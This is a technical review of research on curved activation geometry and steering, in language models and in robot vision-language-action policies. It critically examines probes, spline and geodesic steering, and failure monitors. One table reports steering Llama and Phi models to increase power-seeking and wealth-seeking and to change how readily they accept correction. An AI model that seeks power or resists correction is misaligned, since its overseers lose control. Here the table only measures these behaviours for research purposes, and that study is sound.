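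Wurgaft and colleagues support the pictures with three measurements. They report that distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along an output curve, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.06. The straight path also spread probability over more positions than the path along the curve did. Finally, the reverse search worked for all 30 pairs of positions they tried. The paths it found from outputs were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight paths.

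These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the world model doesn't output a distribution over positions. The researchers constructed one from the activations. For each of 128 positions, they measured the distance from the current activation to the point for that position on the curve, and gave nearby positions a high probability:

probability of position b ∝ exp(−distance to b ÷ 0.5).

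An activation near the curve therefore gets a sharp distribution and one far from it gets a broad one, regardless of what the decoder would draw. The problem is even more direct in the reverse search, because the 128 probabilities can be used to calculate how much further the activation is from one point on the curve than from another. These differences are enough to locate an activation with 64 coordinates, much as a receiver can find its position from differences in its distances to several transmitters. The researchers chose 128 positions so that the answer would be locally unique. A search that matched the probabilities was therefore almost bound to return to the curve.

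The decoded frames don't have this problem, because the decoder was trained on real pictures. They are the main evidence that leaving the curve damages the model's prediction, but they show only one route, and the researchers did not score them.

Also, the world model only predicts the next frame for whatever action it receives. It doesn't choose actions, so the experiment shows only that an edit can change a predicted position. Testing whether an edit can change what a controller does requires a robot policy.

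### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

Another experiment steers a quantity that the model has to estimate. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, the researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Average activations for means from 300 to 700 formed one curve, and those for standard deviations from 20 to 200 formed another. When both varied, the activations formed a surface that the researchers could not reconstruct by adding the two curves. Mean and standard deviation are an exception to the version of the hypothesis in which features combine by addition.

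They then took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100 and tried to raise the mean to 500. Moving halfway along the straight line towards the average activation for 700 shifted the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Moving along a spline kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. Steering with the difference between two probes' weight vectors also distorted the distribution. A path fitted through the whole family of probes preserved the distribution's width, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

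Moving in a straight line between two beliefs doesn't have to widen the distribution. The researchers steered at the last layer, where the scores are little more than weighted sums of the activation's values, so the midpoint of the line roughly averages the scores at its two ends. If the distributions around 300 and 700 were exact bell curves with a standard deviation of 100, averaging their scores would give another bell curve with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Averaging their probabilities would also give a mean of 500, but a standard deviation of 224. The widening therefore depends on how the model's scores differ from ideal ones, perhaps for numbers far from the mean, where the probabilities are tiny.

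The model also leaves the curve without intervention. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, which is a sensible response to surprising evidence. So a wide distribution between two means is an error if the engineer wanted to change only the mean, but it isn't always unnatural. The same caution applies to the scores for weekdays and ages, which count any output away from the curve of averages as unnatural, even if the model would produce it when uncertain between two answers.

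### Learning the curve from data

To fit any of these splines, a researcher must know the quantity's values in advance, label the activations with them, and decide whether the values form a loop. Nobody has that information for most features inside a robot policy.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replaced the spline with a learned measure of distance. They trained an encoder, a small network that compresses activations, to place two activations far apart if the model's output probabilities for them differ greatly. The length of a step is how much it changes the encoder's output, and the steering path is the shortest path by this measure, called a geodesic. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but it doesn't need labels for the prompts or a decision about whether the answers form a loop.

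On the four tasks from Wurgaft and colleagues, the end of the learned path gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability as the better of the straight line and the spline. Its intermediate outputs were more natural for weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible values. However, the method replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the straight line and the spline replaced only 64 dimensions, and Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the stronger effect on the answer. An encoder trained within the 64 dimensions, on distances between activations instead of outputs, had hardly any effect. So the best results came from using information about the outputs, and these experiments give little evidence that the shape of the activations alone is enough to guide an intervention.

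*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to steer along a curved path without requiring a continuous quantity. The method represents each activation by products of up to two or three of its coordinates and reduces these products to a few dimensions. It adds a steering vector in this reduced space, converts the result approximately back into an activation, and restores what the reduction left out. A straight step in the reduced space becomes a curved step in activation space, with a direction and length that depend on the starting activation.

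They tested four behaviours with multiple-choice questions and four tones of voice with open-ended ones, in two small language models. The table gives the increase in the probability of the matching choice, in percentage points, or the increase in a score out of 100 from a language model acting as judge:

| Behaviour or tone | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
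|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Seeking wealth | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

The curved method did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 5. In Phi, the straight method hardly affected the multiple-choice answers but changed the tone of open-ended ones by 61 to 90 points. Its settings may therefore have been unsuitable for the multiple-choice questions, so the curved method's largest gains could partly reflect a weak baseline.

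Raval and colleagues also tried to show directly that the activations are curved. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations into codes. They then found the path between two codes that moves the reconstructed activation the shortest distance, and divided that distance by the straight-line distance between the codes. They treat a ratio other than 1 as evidence of curvature, but the scale of an autoencoder's codes is arbitrary. If the codes represented a perfectly flat set of activations at a third of its original size, the ratio would be 3 everywhere. Variation in the ratio is better evidence that something other than scale is involved, though it may also arise because the autoencoder stretches some regions more than others.

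### Why ordinary steering vectors fail

Steering vectors were known to be unreliable before anyone proposed curvature as the reason. Raval and colleagues review studies in which a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs and some vectors pushed the behaviour the opposite way. Wurgaft and colleagues also describe less fluent and less varied text and unintended side effects, and attribute such problems to treating a curved space as flat.

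Curvature can make straight steering fail. Raval and colleagues showed this with artificial data by placing two groups of points on a sphere and varying its radius. Straight and curved steering worked about equally well on a large sphere, which is nearly flat, but on a small one straight steps moved the points well off the surface, and larger steps moved them farther off. This agrees with Braun's finding that steering is less reliable for behaviours whose examples do not separate cleanly along the steering vector.

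The cause is harder to isolate in real models. Raval and colleagues divided the examples of one behaviour into clusters and found that the best vector for a cluster often pointed in a quite different direction from the overall vector. A curve would produce this pattern, since the right vector on a circle depends on the starting angle, but several unrelated groups of questions in a flat space would produce it too.

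An intervention can also fail because the vector is the wrong size. *The Shape of Beliefs* cites evidence that small changes to an activation often have almost no effect on the output, while large ones produce nonsense. A failure caused by the vector's size can therefore be mistaken for evidence that its direction is wrong.

An engineer can check whether a straight direction is adequate by measuring the effect of steering at several strengths. According to work that Wurgaft and colleagues cite, if a concept lies along a direction, each additional unit of the steering vector raises the logarithm of the concept's probability by about the same amount. If the measurements show this steady rise, the curve may not matter over that range.

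### Training the shape instead of editing it

If the shape of the activations controls behaviour, an imperfect shape should cause mistakes, and repairing it should correct them. Todd and colleagues tested this on the month questions that Llama 3.1 8B gets wrong when the sum of the starting month and the number of months added is large.

They trained a small adapter, a set of additional weights, in layer 4 and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training error depended only on activations at layer 18, not on the model's answers. Its first term measured how far the average activation for each starting month, and for each number of months added, was from an ideal position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The model uses these kinds of circle for ordinary addition. A second term kept the activations for the same value from collapsing into a single point. They trained the adapter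 on sums up to 24 and tested it on sums up to 96.

Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, about the same as the 71.9 percent from ordinary training on correct answers. Both figures come from the best settings that the researchers found. When they chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both kinds of training reached 62.8 percent. Several variations help to explain the improvement:

| Training target | Accuracy |
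|---|---|
| No training | 36.3% |
| Ideal circles, with the values shuffled | 10.2% |
| Ideal circles in randomly chosen planes | 28.4% |
| The numbers themselves, read by linear probes | 45.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| The model's own averages, moved further apart | 61.9% |
| Ideal circles | 73.3% |

Shuffled values and random planes made the model worse, so the target has to match the arrangement that the model already uses. Evenly spaced points on a line produced about two thirds of the circle's improvement, and so did spreading out the model's own imperfect averages, which means the target does not have to be a circle. Much of the benefit seems to come from making the values easier to tell apart, with a further gain from the circular arrangement.

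The circular arrangement mattered even less for line breaks. The model stores the character count along a curve, but a target on a straight line worked nearly as well as a curved one. Training the count towards an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, and training the model so that a linear probe read the count correctly reduced it to 7.9. Ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

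Copying only the cleaner circles into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37.3 percent. Todd and colleagues traced most of the missing improvement to the 16 directions at layer 18 along which the two models' activations differed most. Copying those directions raised accuracy to 68.9 percent, while copying 16 random directions had no effect.

These 16 directions mainly carry the sum. When the researchers replaced each prompt's coordinates in them with the average over prompts with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5 percent. When they instead averaged over prompts that add the same number of months, it fell to 22.2 percent. Training the model to represent the two inputs more cleanly thus led it to compute a cleaner sum, which it stored largely outside the circles the training had targeted.

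The transplant may have failed because it came too late, so it doesn't show that the circles are irrelevant. The model adds the two numbers at layer 18, and later layers may no longer use cleaner copies of the inputs after that. But the result does count against a simple version of the claim that geometry controls behaviour, in which an activation with the right shape is enough to produce the right answer, because an edit also has to reach a variable that later layers still use.

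This suggests a narrower reading of the weekday experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28, when the model had nearly finished computing the answer, and replaced everything that distinguished one weekday prompt from another. Such an edit supplies a new answer whatever curve the answers lie on. The curve determines which answers appear between one value and the next, so following it helps keep those intermediate answers sensible. To test whether the model also uses the circles to calculate the answer, researchers could transplant the cleaner circles into an earlier layer, before the addition, and check whether the original model then adds more accurately.

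## Reading and steering robot policies

Unlike the Mountain Car world model, a robot policy chooses actions, so researchers can edit its activations, run the arm and measure what it does. The run is a closed loop because each action changes the next camera image, which changes the next activation. Errors can build up from step to step, but the policy also gets chances to correct them.

### Two designs and where a probe attaches

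A VLA is built around a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text. VLAs differ in how they turn the VLM's activations into motor commands. OpenVLA and π0-FAST reassign some rarely used tokens in the VLM's vocabulary to motor commands and output them one at a time, as a language model outputs words. A decoder then turns the tokens into numbers, such as how far the hand should move.

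π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA add a second network, the action expert, which produces the numbers directly by flow matching. It starts from random noise a₀ and refines it in M steps:

aₘ₊₁ = aₘ + (1/M) · f(aₘ, m, VLM activations),

where f is the action expert. Suppose the right command is to move 2.0 cm to the right, the noise happens to start at −0.8 cm, and M is 10. A well-trained expert outputs 2.8 at every step, so each step adds 0.28 cm and the tenth arrives at 2.0 cm.

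In the VLM, a layer has one activation for each image patch and each word, and researchers usually average these activations before fitting a probe. In the action expert, a layer has one activation for each command in the chunk at each refinement step. By the last few steps, the expert's input is already close to the finished commands, so a probe that reads the commands there shows little about how the network computed them.

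### Linear probes on four policies

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted linear probes to both designs. They ran π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and on DROID, a dataset of people operating real arms. They ran OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another set of real recordings. They averaged the VLM's activations over all tokens, held out 10 percent of the data, and reported the best layer for each quantity:

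| Quantity | Linear probe |
|---|---|
| Position of the hand | R² from 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Roll, pitch and yaw of the hand | R² from 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Whether the gripper is open | Nearly perfect accuracy |
| Commands to move or turn the hand | R² well below that for position and orientation, and about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO |

Some of these policies receive the arm's measured state as an input. If that input includes the hand's position, a perfect probe shows only that the network has kept that input. If it includes joint angles instead, the network has to compute the hand's position, which is a non-linear function of the angles. OpenVLA is the most informative case, since it receives a single image and no measurements. The lowest R² for position was 0.81, so OpenVLA must infer much of the hand's position from the image.

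The scores also depend on the data split, and Buurmeijer and colleagues do not say whether they held out whole episodes or single frames. Neighbouring frames of a robot video are nearly identical. If the held-out frames were a random 10 percent, 99 percent of them would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A probe on π0.5 has about 2,000 weights, so it could do well partly by recognising the particular scene. Choosing the best layer by its score on the held-out data inflates the results a little further.

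Angles add another problem because the probes predicted roll, pitch and yaw as plain numbers. Suppose a gripper stays within 10 degrees of pointing straight down, which the labels record as a roll of 180 degrees. The label then jumps between values near 180 and −180. Even if the network stores the angle perfectly as a sine and a cosine, the best linear probe for the label has an R² of 0.74 and a typical error of 90 degrees. The lower scores for orientation could therefore come from the labels, the network or both. Probes for the sine and cosine would distinguish these explanations.

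The low scores for commands are also hard to interpret. The labels were the commands recorded in the datasets, averaged over each chunk, and human operators do not move the same way every time. If half the variance in their movements is unpredictable from the scene, no probe can exceed an R² of 0.5. Buurmeijer and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that policies trained on more varied demonstrations may represent several possible actions at once. In addition, the action expert computes the command in π0 and π0.5, but the probes read only the VLM.

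### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues then used the probes to steer. Their controller acts only when the probe's reading leaves a chosen range, and then makes the smallest edit that brings the reading back to the nearest limit.

If the probe's reading is w·x + b, where x is the activation, then an edit u changes the reading by w·u. This product is the length of w times the length of u times the cosine of the angle between them. For a given change in the reading, u is therefore shortest when it is parallel to w, which gives

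u = (limit − reading) · w ÷ ‖w‖².

Suppose a probe for the height of the hand in centimetres has weights (3, 4) and b = 0, and the activation is (1, 3). The reading is 15 cm. If the upper limit is 10 cm, the edit is −5 × (3, 4) ÷ 25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (0.4, 2.2), which gives a reading of 10 cm. The edit has length 1, while changing only the second number would require an edit of length 1.25.

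The activation x here is an average over tokens, and the controller shifts it by adding u to every token. Adding N·u to only one of the N tokens would change the average by the same amount, but the total squared length of the edit would be N times as large.

This edit always changes the probe's reading, but it may not change the arm's movement, since even an accurate probe's weights can steer poorly. To test the effect on movement, Buurmeijer and colleagues added multiples of the probe weights at one layer of π0 or π0-FAST and averaged the resulting commands over 50 simulated episodes. For all six movement and rotation commands, larger edits generally produced larger changes in the average command. The gripper responded less regularly, and edits in later layers had less effect, perhaps because activations there are larger. These results are better evidence of steering than a change in the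 probe's reading, but the average can change even if the vector works in some situations and fails in others. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes a similar edit that uses a classifier's weights as the steering vector.

### Lifts, grasps and choices in a closed loop

For the closed-loop trials, Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 in the simulator and on a real arm, with probes fitted to 50 runs of the unsteered policy. One experiment limited a continuous quantity. While carrying an object, the simulated hand had to lift it by at most 10 cm, or in other runs by at least 20 cm. The controller greatly increased the share of runs that kept within the limit, and most tasks still succeeded. The alternatives gave mixed results:

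- Asking for a lower or higher lift in the instruction had no meaningful effect.
- Drawing up to 100 action chunks at each decision and picking one that kept within the limit worked in fewer than 10 percent of runs, and made inference almost seven times as slow. The controller added about 1 percent.
- Value vectors, a method from Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, which sets selected neurons to a fixed value, satisfied the upper limit in about 74 percent of runs and the lower limit in none.
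- Clipping the motor commands themselves worked well. For the lower limit it needed a margin of 4 cm, because the arm cannot rise far in one step and has to start early.

Repeated sampling failed, which suggests that steering produces lifts outside the policy's usual range. But clipping worked, so an engineer who only wants to limit height doesn't need access to the activations.

Clipping cannot easily choose how to hold a mug or which object to pick up. The table gives the share of runs with the preferred choice:

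| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Instruction | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic bowl, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

In 50 runs per method on the real arm, grasps of the mug's handle rose from 7 to 37, an increase far too large to be chance. Every method still grasped the mug, so the edits did not produce a useless average of two grasps. One plausible reason is that the action expert generates a complete new action chunk from the edited activations and has learned to generate workable ones.

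However, these choices are binary, the case where the linear representation hypothesis works best. Only the lift trials involve a continuous quantity, and they tested whether it stayed on one side of a limit, not whether the engineer could set it to 12 or 17 cm. A closed loop also compensates for an imprecise direction, because the controller takes a new reading at every decision and pushes again if necessary. Good results in these trials therefore do not show that lift height lies along a straight line.

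### Neurons for "slow" and "low"

Häon and colleagues had steered speed and height earlier, without fitting any probe. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed value vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. Comparing that vector with the model's vocabulary shows which tokens it makes more likely. Häon and colleagues picked groups of neurons whose top tokens related to fast, slow, high or low, and held those neurons at a constant level while the policy ran.

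In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the hand moved on average 28 percent further when steered with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. That comparison doesn't show whether both groups had an effect, since the "slow" neurons alone would produce a difference if they slowed the hand. Trials with π0-FAST on a real arm suggest that this may be the case. "Low" gave the lowest paths and "slow" the slowest movements, but "high" and "fast" looked much like the unsteered policy. In the speed trials, the arm always executed the unsteered commands while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done at each moment, so speed steering was not tested in a closed loop.

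Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movements as fast and high. The later lift trials were also one-sided, since value vectors kept lifts low but never made them high enough. If height were a single direction that the policy used evenly, moving along it should both raise and lower lifts. But "high" and "low" were separate groups of neurons, chosen by their words, so the one-sided result may only mean that one group was a poor choice.

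### Why speed resists a fixed vector

In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) concluded that speed and vertical movement are "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable" in SmolVLA and π0.5. A linear classifier separated SmolVLA's fastest moments from its slowest almost perfectly in the action expert's later refinement steps. Even at the start of refinement, when the expert's input was still noise, accuracy exceeded 93 percent in its deeper layers. In the VLM, accuracy was at most 87 percent. But steering with fixed directions was unreliable, and attempts to raise speed often changed it the same way as attempts to lower it.

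Their own method replaces the fixed vector with a learned map. To slow the arm down, it works like this:

1. Record activations in the action expert, each with the speed of its command, and keep the fastest and the slowest.
2. Match the fast activations to slow ones so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem.
3. While the robot runs, check each activation with a linear classifier. If it counts as fast, find the nearest recorded fast activation and look up its slow counterpart.
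4. Move the activation halfway towards that counterpart.

Moving all the way slowed the arm more but caused more failed tasks. At the halfway setting, the method could both speed up and slow down the arm in both models. On a set of longer tasks it slowed the arm significantly, while success fell from 96 to 90 percent. The map also worked on tasks not used to build it, though the effect was weakest on the most varied set. The method could both increase and decrease vertical movement only in π0.5, and this reduced task success more than changing speed did, because an arm that hardly rises cannot lift an object into a basket.

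Khayatan and colleagues explain the failure of fixed vectors with a two-dimensional plot in which the fast and slow activations form clouds of different shapes. Adding a fixed vector shifts a cloud without changing its shape, so it cannot make one cloud match the other. But a steering vector only has to change the speed, not make the clouds match. The clouds probably also reflect differences other than speed, since an arm tends to slow down as it approaches an object.

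A simpler explanation doesn't require a curved code. Speed is the length of a movement, whatever its direction. Suppose the activation contains a displacement d, positive to the right and negative to the left, together with its size |d|, and the command depends only on d. Fast movements have the activations (2, 2) and (−2, 2), and slow ones (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A linear classifier can separate fast from slow perfectly by the second number. Adding the difference between their averages, (0, −1.5), changes only that number, so the command stays the same. Subtracting from d instead slows rightward movements but speeds up leftward ones. No single vector can therefore steer speed in both directions, even though displacement is encoded along a straight line. The transport map succeeds because it pairs each fast movement with the slow one in the same direction.

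This could also explain why raising and lowering speed sometimes had the same effect. For example, if the movements are 1 cm to the right, left, up and down, adding 0.5 cm to the right changes the speeds to 1.5, 0.5, 1.12 and 1.12, which raises the average from 1 to 1.06. Adding 0.5 cm to the left gives the same average. The measure of vertical movement has the same property because it adds up rises and falls alike.

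A fixed direction may have worked in the trials by Buurmeijer and colleagues because the lift they measured is a height gained in one direction. They also applied the lift limits only while the arm was carrying the object, and Khayatan and colleagues object that this earlier method has to pause its edits for tasks to succeed. Khayatan and colleagues edit the action expert with their own method, but they tried adding the difference between two averages only in the VLM. The only straight baseline they tested in the expert used the weights of a regression.

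### Sparse features and subspaces

Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to find the features automatically. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes steering with this method as holding one feature at a large value while the policy runs. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that the large majority of such features correspond to memorized sequences from particular training demonstrations. Some were more general, including features for basic movements. Steering the general features changed the robot's behaviour in ways that matched their apparent meaning, across tasks and scenes.

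A memorized feature marks a stretch of one recorded movement. Strengthening it might make the robot repeat that stretch, but there is no reason to expect it to make the hand go higher or faster by a controlled amount. Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets leads to more memorization, while training on larger and more varied ones leads to more general features. How well single directions describe a policy may therefore depend on its training data as much as on the quantity being represented. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single directions with small blocks of several dimensions, because position and motion may not fit in a single dimension.

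A whole subspace can also be the unit of steering. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, collected activations from successful and failed runs of a task and built a matrix called a conceptor from each set. A conceptor keeps the directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. A direction with variance λ keeps a share of

λ ÷ (λ + α⁻²),

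where α is a setting. With α = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 percent of its size and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20 percent. Miao and colleagues combined the two matrices so that the result favours directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. They then replaced each activation in the action expert with a mixture of itself and its filtered version.

On ten long simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of a partly trained π0.5 from 43 to 80 percent. Adding a single vector, the difference between the averages for success and failure, raised it only to 47 percent, and steering with sparse features raised it to 60 percent. The useful subspace had about ten dimensions out of 1,024. Miao and colleagues infer that a single direction cannot capture what separates success from failure.

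The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the two methods use different information. The single vector is the difference between two averages, while a conceptor subtracts the average before it measures the variance. The first method adds its vector and the second rescales, so the gap between them isn't due only to the number of dimensions, one against ten. Success is also binary, so these results provide little evidence about how a policy represents height, speed or angle.

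### Progress as a warning signal

For some uses, a probe only needs to predict a quantity reliably, however the model encodes it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They used only successful runs, where the label is the fraction of time left. On new successful runs, the probe reached an R² of 0.83, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percent of the task. A probe on the VLM that π0.5 was built from, before any robot training, reached an R² of 0.69.

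The monitor compares the probe's estimate of how much of the task remains with the amount expected from the elapsed time. Suppose successful runs last 200 steps on average. After 150 steps, 25 percent of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 60 percent remains, the robot is 35 percentage points behind, and the monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds its threshold. The calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds, because the policy has already produced the activations.

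In simulation, the probe separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.91, and 0.90 on tasks it had not been trained on. Two monitors that detected unusual camera images did almost as well on familiar tasks but fell to about 0.67 on new ones. The probe's alarms often came late. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, it had caught 19 percent of failures by halfway through the episode and 64 percent by the end.

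On a real arm, the AUC for telling failed moments from normal ones ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 on five tasks. On the sixth, pouring coffee beans into a bowl, it was 0.26, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that beans can spill even when the policy acts normally, and that a spill takes up little of the image. The arm may then finish pouring on schedule, so its progress would not reveal the failure. But the evidence from this task is unstable. Each task had only 20 runs, and the AUC for pouring was 0.84 when the probe had trained on other tasks. The paper also reports an average AUC of 0.78 over the six tasks, while the listed values average 0.72.

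### Past frames that a probe can read

A policy needs more than one camera image, or a measurement of speed, to determine how fast something is moving. Some policies receive earlier frames. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested what three of them, CronusVLA and two sizes of Octo, do with the previous frame.

A linear probe on the activations could recover the previous frame's scene with an R² of up to 0.40 in the smaller Octo, but most of a scene stays the same between frames. When Liao and Cao removed everything they could predict from the current frame, the R² for the remainder was at most 0.02 across 81 versions of the probe. The other two models gave similar results. The remainder includes whatever changed unpredictably between frames, so these activations contain almost no linearly readable information about unpredictable motion, though a non-linear probe might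 find more.

To see whether Octo uses the previous frame, Liao and Cao replaced its activations at one layer with those from another episode and measured how much the predicted action changed. They subtracted the change that occurs anyway because Octo's actions are partly random. They did this with the current frame intact and with it blacked out:

| Layer | Effect with current frame intact | Effect with current frame black |
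|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

From layer 6 onwards, the replacement has little effect, even though a probe can still read the earlier scene there with an R² above 0.30. The policy therefore hardly uses this information. Blocking the output's access to the previous frame confirmed that the frame's influence drops sharply at layer 6.

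Octo appears to rely on the past more when it loses the present. Liao and Cao go further and conclude that it uses the past only then, but the first column shows that in the early layers a wrong previous frame changes the action considerably even when the current one is intact. CronusVLA relied on the past less when the current frame was black, with an effect of 0.036 compared with 0.050 normally. Replacing its history with another episode's also moved its action towards that episode's action, which happened only weakly in Octo. So two policies can give similar probe results and still respond differently to the same edit. All of these tests used single predictions on recorded frames, so they don't show how the differences affect a complete task.

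### Paths and forces

There is less evidence about whole trajectories. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied six robot policies in closed loops, partly by inserting activations while the policies ran. Liao and Cao report that Grant and colleagues found that images drive the actions more than the instruction does, whatever the policy's design. We learn little from this about how a policy represents a path. Transplanting whole activations could redirect an arm whether the representation is linear or curved, so it cannot show how an engineer could bend a path slightly or make it pass a mug on the other side.

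These studies measure positions, orientations, displacements, speeds, gripper openings and task success, but none decodes or steers contact force or torque. Results for position do not apply to force, because a hand can press lightly or hard without moving. Suppose an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. The hand presses on a table top with 5 newtons when its target is 5 mm below the surface and with 20 newtons when the target is 20 mm below, although it stays at the surface in both cases. An edit that lowers the target by those 15 mm therefore quadruples the force, whereas the same edit in free air moves the hand down by 15 mm.

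Researchers studying the motor cortex separated force from movement by having monkeys push without moving their arms. A similar test for a robot policy would have the arm press on a fixed surface with different forces, then check whether a probe can read the force while the hand's position stays the same. The policy might have little information about the force, however. A policy could estimate it by comparing the position set by its last command with the hand's actual position, but π0.5 receives only the current images, the joint readings and the instruction, not its previous command.

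## Predicting and changing what an action will do

Most probes of robot policies estimate a quantity at the current moment, such as the height of the hand. Choosing between actions requires predicting the quantity after each action, such as how high a mug will be once the arm has carried out its next eight commands. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis for this purpose, with probe weights that depend on the action and a steering vector that depends on the state.

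### Weights that depend on the action

Suppose an activation contains the height h of a mug and a number g, which is 1 if the gripper holds the mug and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lifts the hand by u centimetres, the mug's height afterwards is

h + g·u.

When the gripper moves vertically by u cm, a mug's new height is h + gu, where h is its current height in cm and g is 1 if the gripper is holding it and 0 if not. A linear probe on the activation (h, g) with fixed weights cannot predict the new height for every action. Adding a separate term for u doesn't help, because the same lift raises a mug in the gripper but not one on the table. For any particular action, however, the formula is linear in (h, g), with weights (1, 5) for a 5 cm lift and (1, −3) for a 3 cm descent.

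In the general definition, x is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, λ(x) is the activation, and F_u(x) is the state after the action chunk u. A quantity ψ admits linear probing if every chunk has a weight vector γ(u) such that

ψ(F_u(x)) = λ(x) · γ(u)

for all states x. The weights can depend on the chunk in any way, but they must be the same in every state.

Readouts of this kind are older than VLAs. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) describes a system's state as a short list of predictions. Any other sequence of actions and observations has its own weight vector, and multiplying the list by that vector predicts the sequence's outcome.

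By contrast, *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) used probes with fixed weights to predict how OpenVLA's embedding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Probes on the activations did better than probes on the current embedding. But the robot always carried out the policy's own actions, which the activations largely determine. A probe trained on such data can learn what usually happens next, but not what a different action would have done.

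Jeong and colleagues say that a quantity admits linear steering in a given state if adding larger multiples of some vector to the activation never lowers the quantity's expected value after the action. The vector can differ from state to state. The definition is lenient, since even a vector that has no effect on the policy satisfies it.

### The signature of an action

The weights γ(u) have to summarize an entire action chunk, including the order of its movements. Jeong and colleagues use the signature, a list of numbers that describes a path. Its first level is the net change in each coordinate, and its second level also captures the area between the path and the straight line joining its ends (Chevyrev and Kormilitzin, 2016, *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning*).

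For a vehicle with forward speed v (control 1) and turning rate ω (control 2), the first level consists of the distance driven, S¹, and the total turn, S². The superscripts are labels, not powers. One of the second-level terms is

S²¹ = ∫∫ ω(s) · v(t) ds dt, over all times s < t,

which multiplies each bit of driving by the turn that came before it. Suppose the vehicle turns by 0.5 radians and drives 2 metres. S¹ is 2 and S² is 0.5 in either order, but S²¹ is 1 if it turns first and 0 if it drives first. Higher levels multiply three or more controls at successive times.

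The signature of a path doesn't depend on how fast one moves along it, so Jeong and colleagues add time as an extra control that always equals 1. Chevyrev and Kormilitzin explain that the product of any two terms is a sum of higher-level terms, for example S¹ × S² = S¹² + S²¹. A weighted sum of enough terms can therefore express complicated non-linear functions of the action.

### Probes exist in enough dimensions

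Jeong and colleagues' first theorem covers systems in which each control's effect is proportional to the size of the control but can also depend on the state. For any finite list of quantities, any closed and bounded set of starting states and any permitted error, there is a finite-dimensional activation from which action-conditioned probes predict all the quantities within that error. The probes' weights are linear functions of the signature.

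The proof uses the Chen–Fliess series, an expansion from the 1970s and 1980s that works like a Taylor series for controlled systems:

ψ(F_u(x)) = Σ (coefficient at x) × (signature term of u).

The coefficients are repeated rates of change of the quantity and depend only on the starting state, while the signature terms depend only on the action. The representation stores the coefficients in the activation, uses the signature terms as weights, and cuts off the series once the remainder is small enough.

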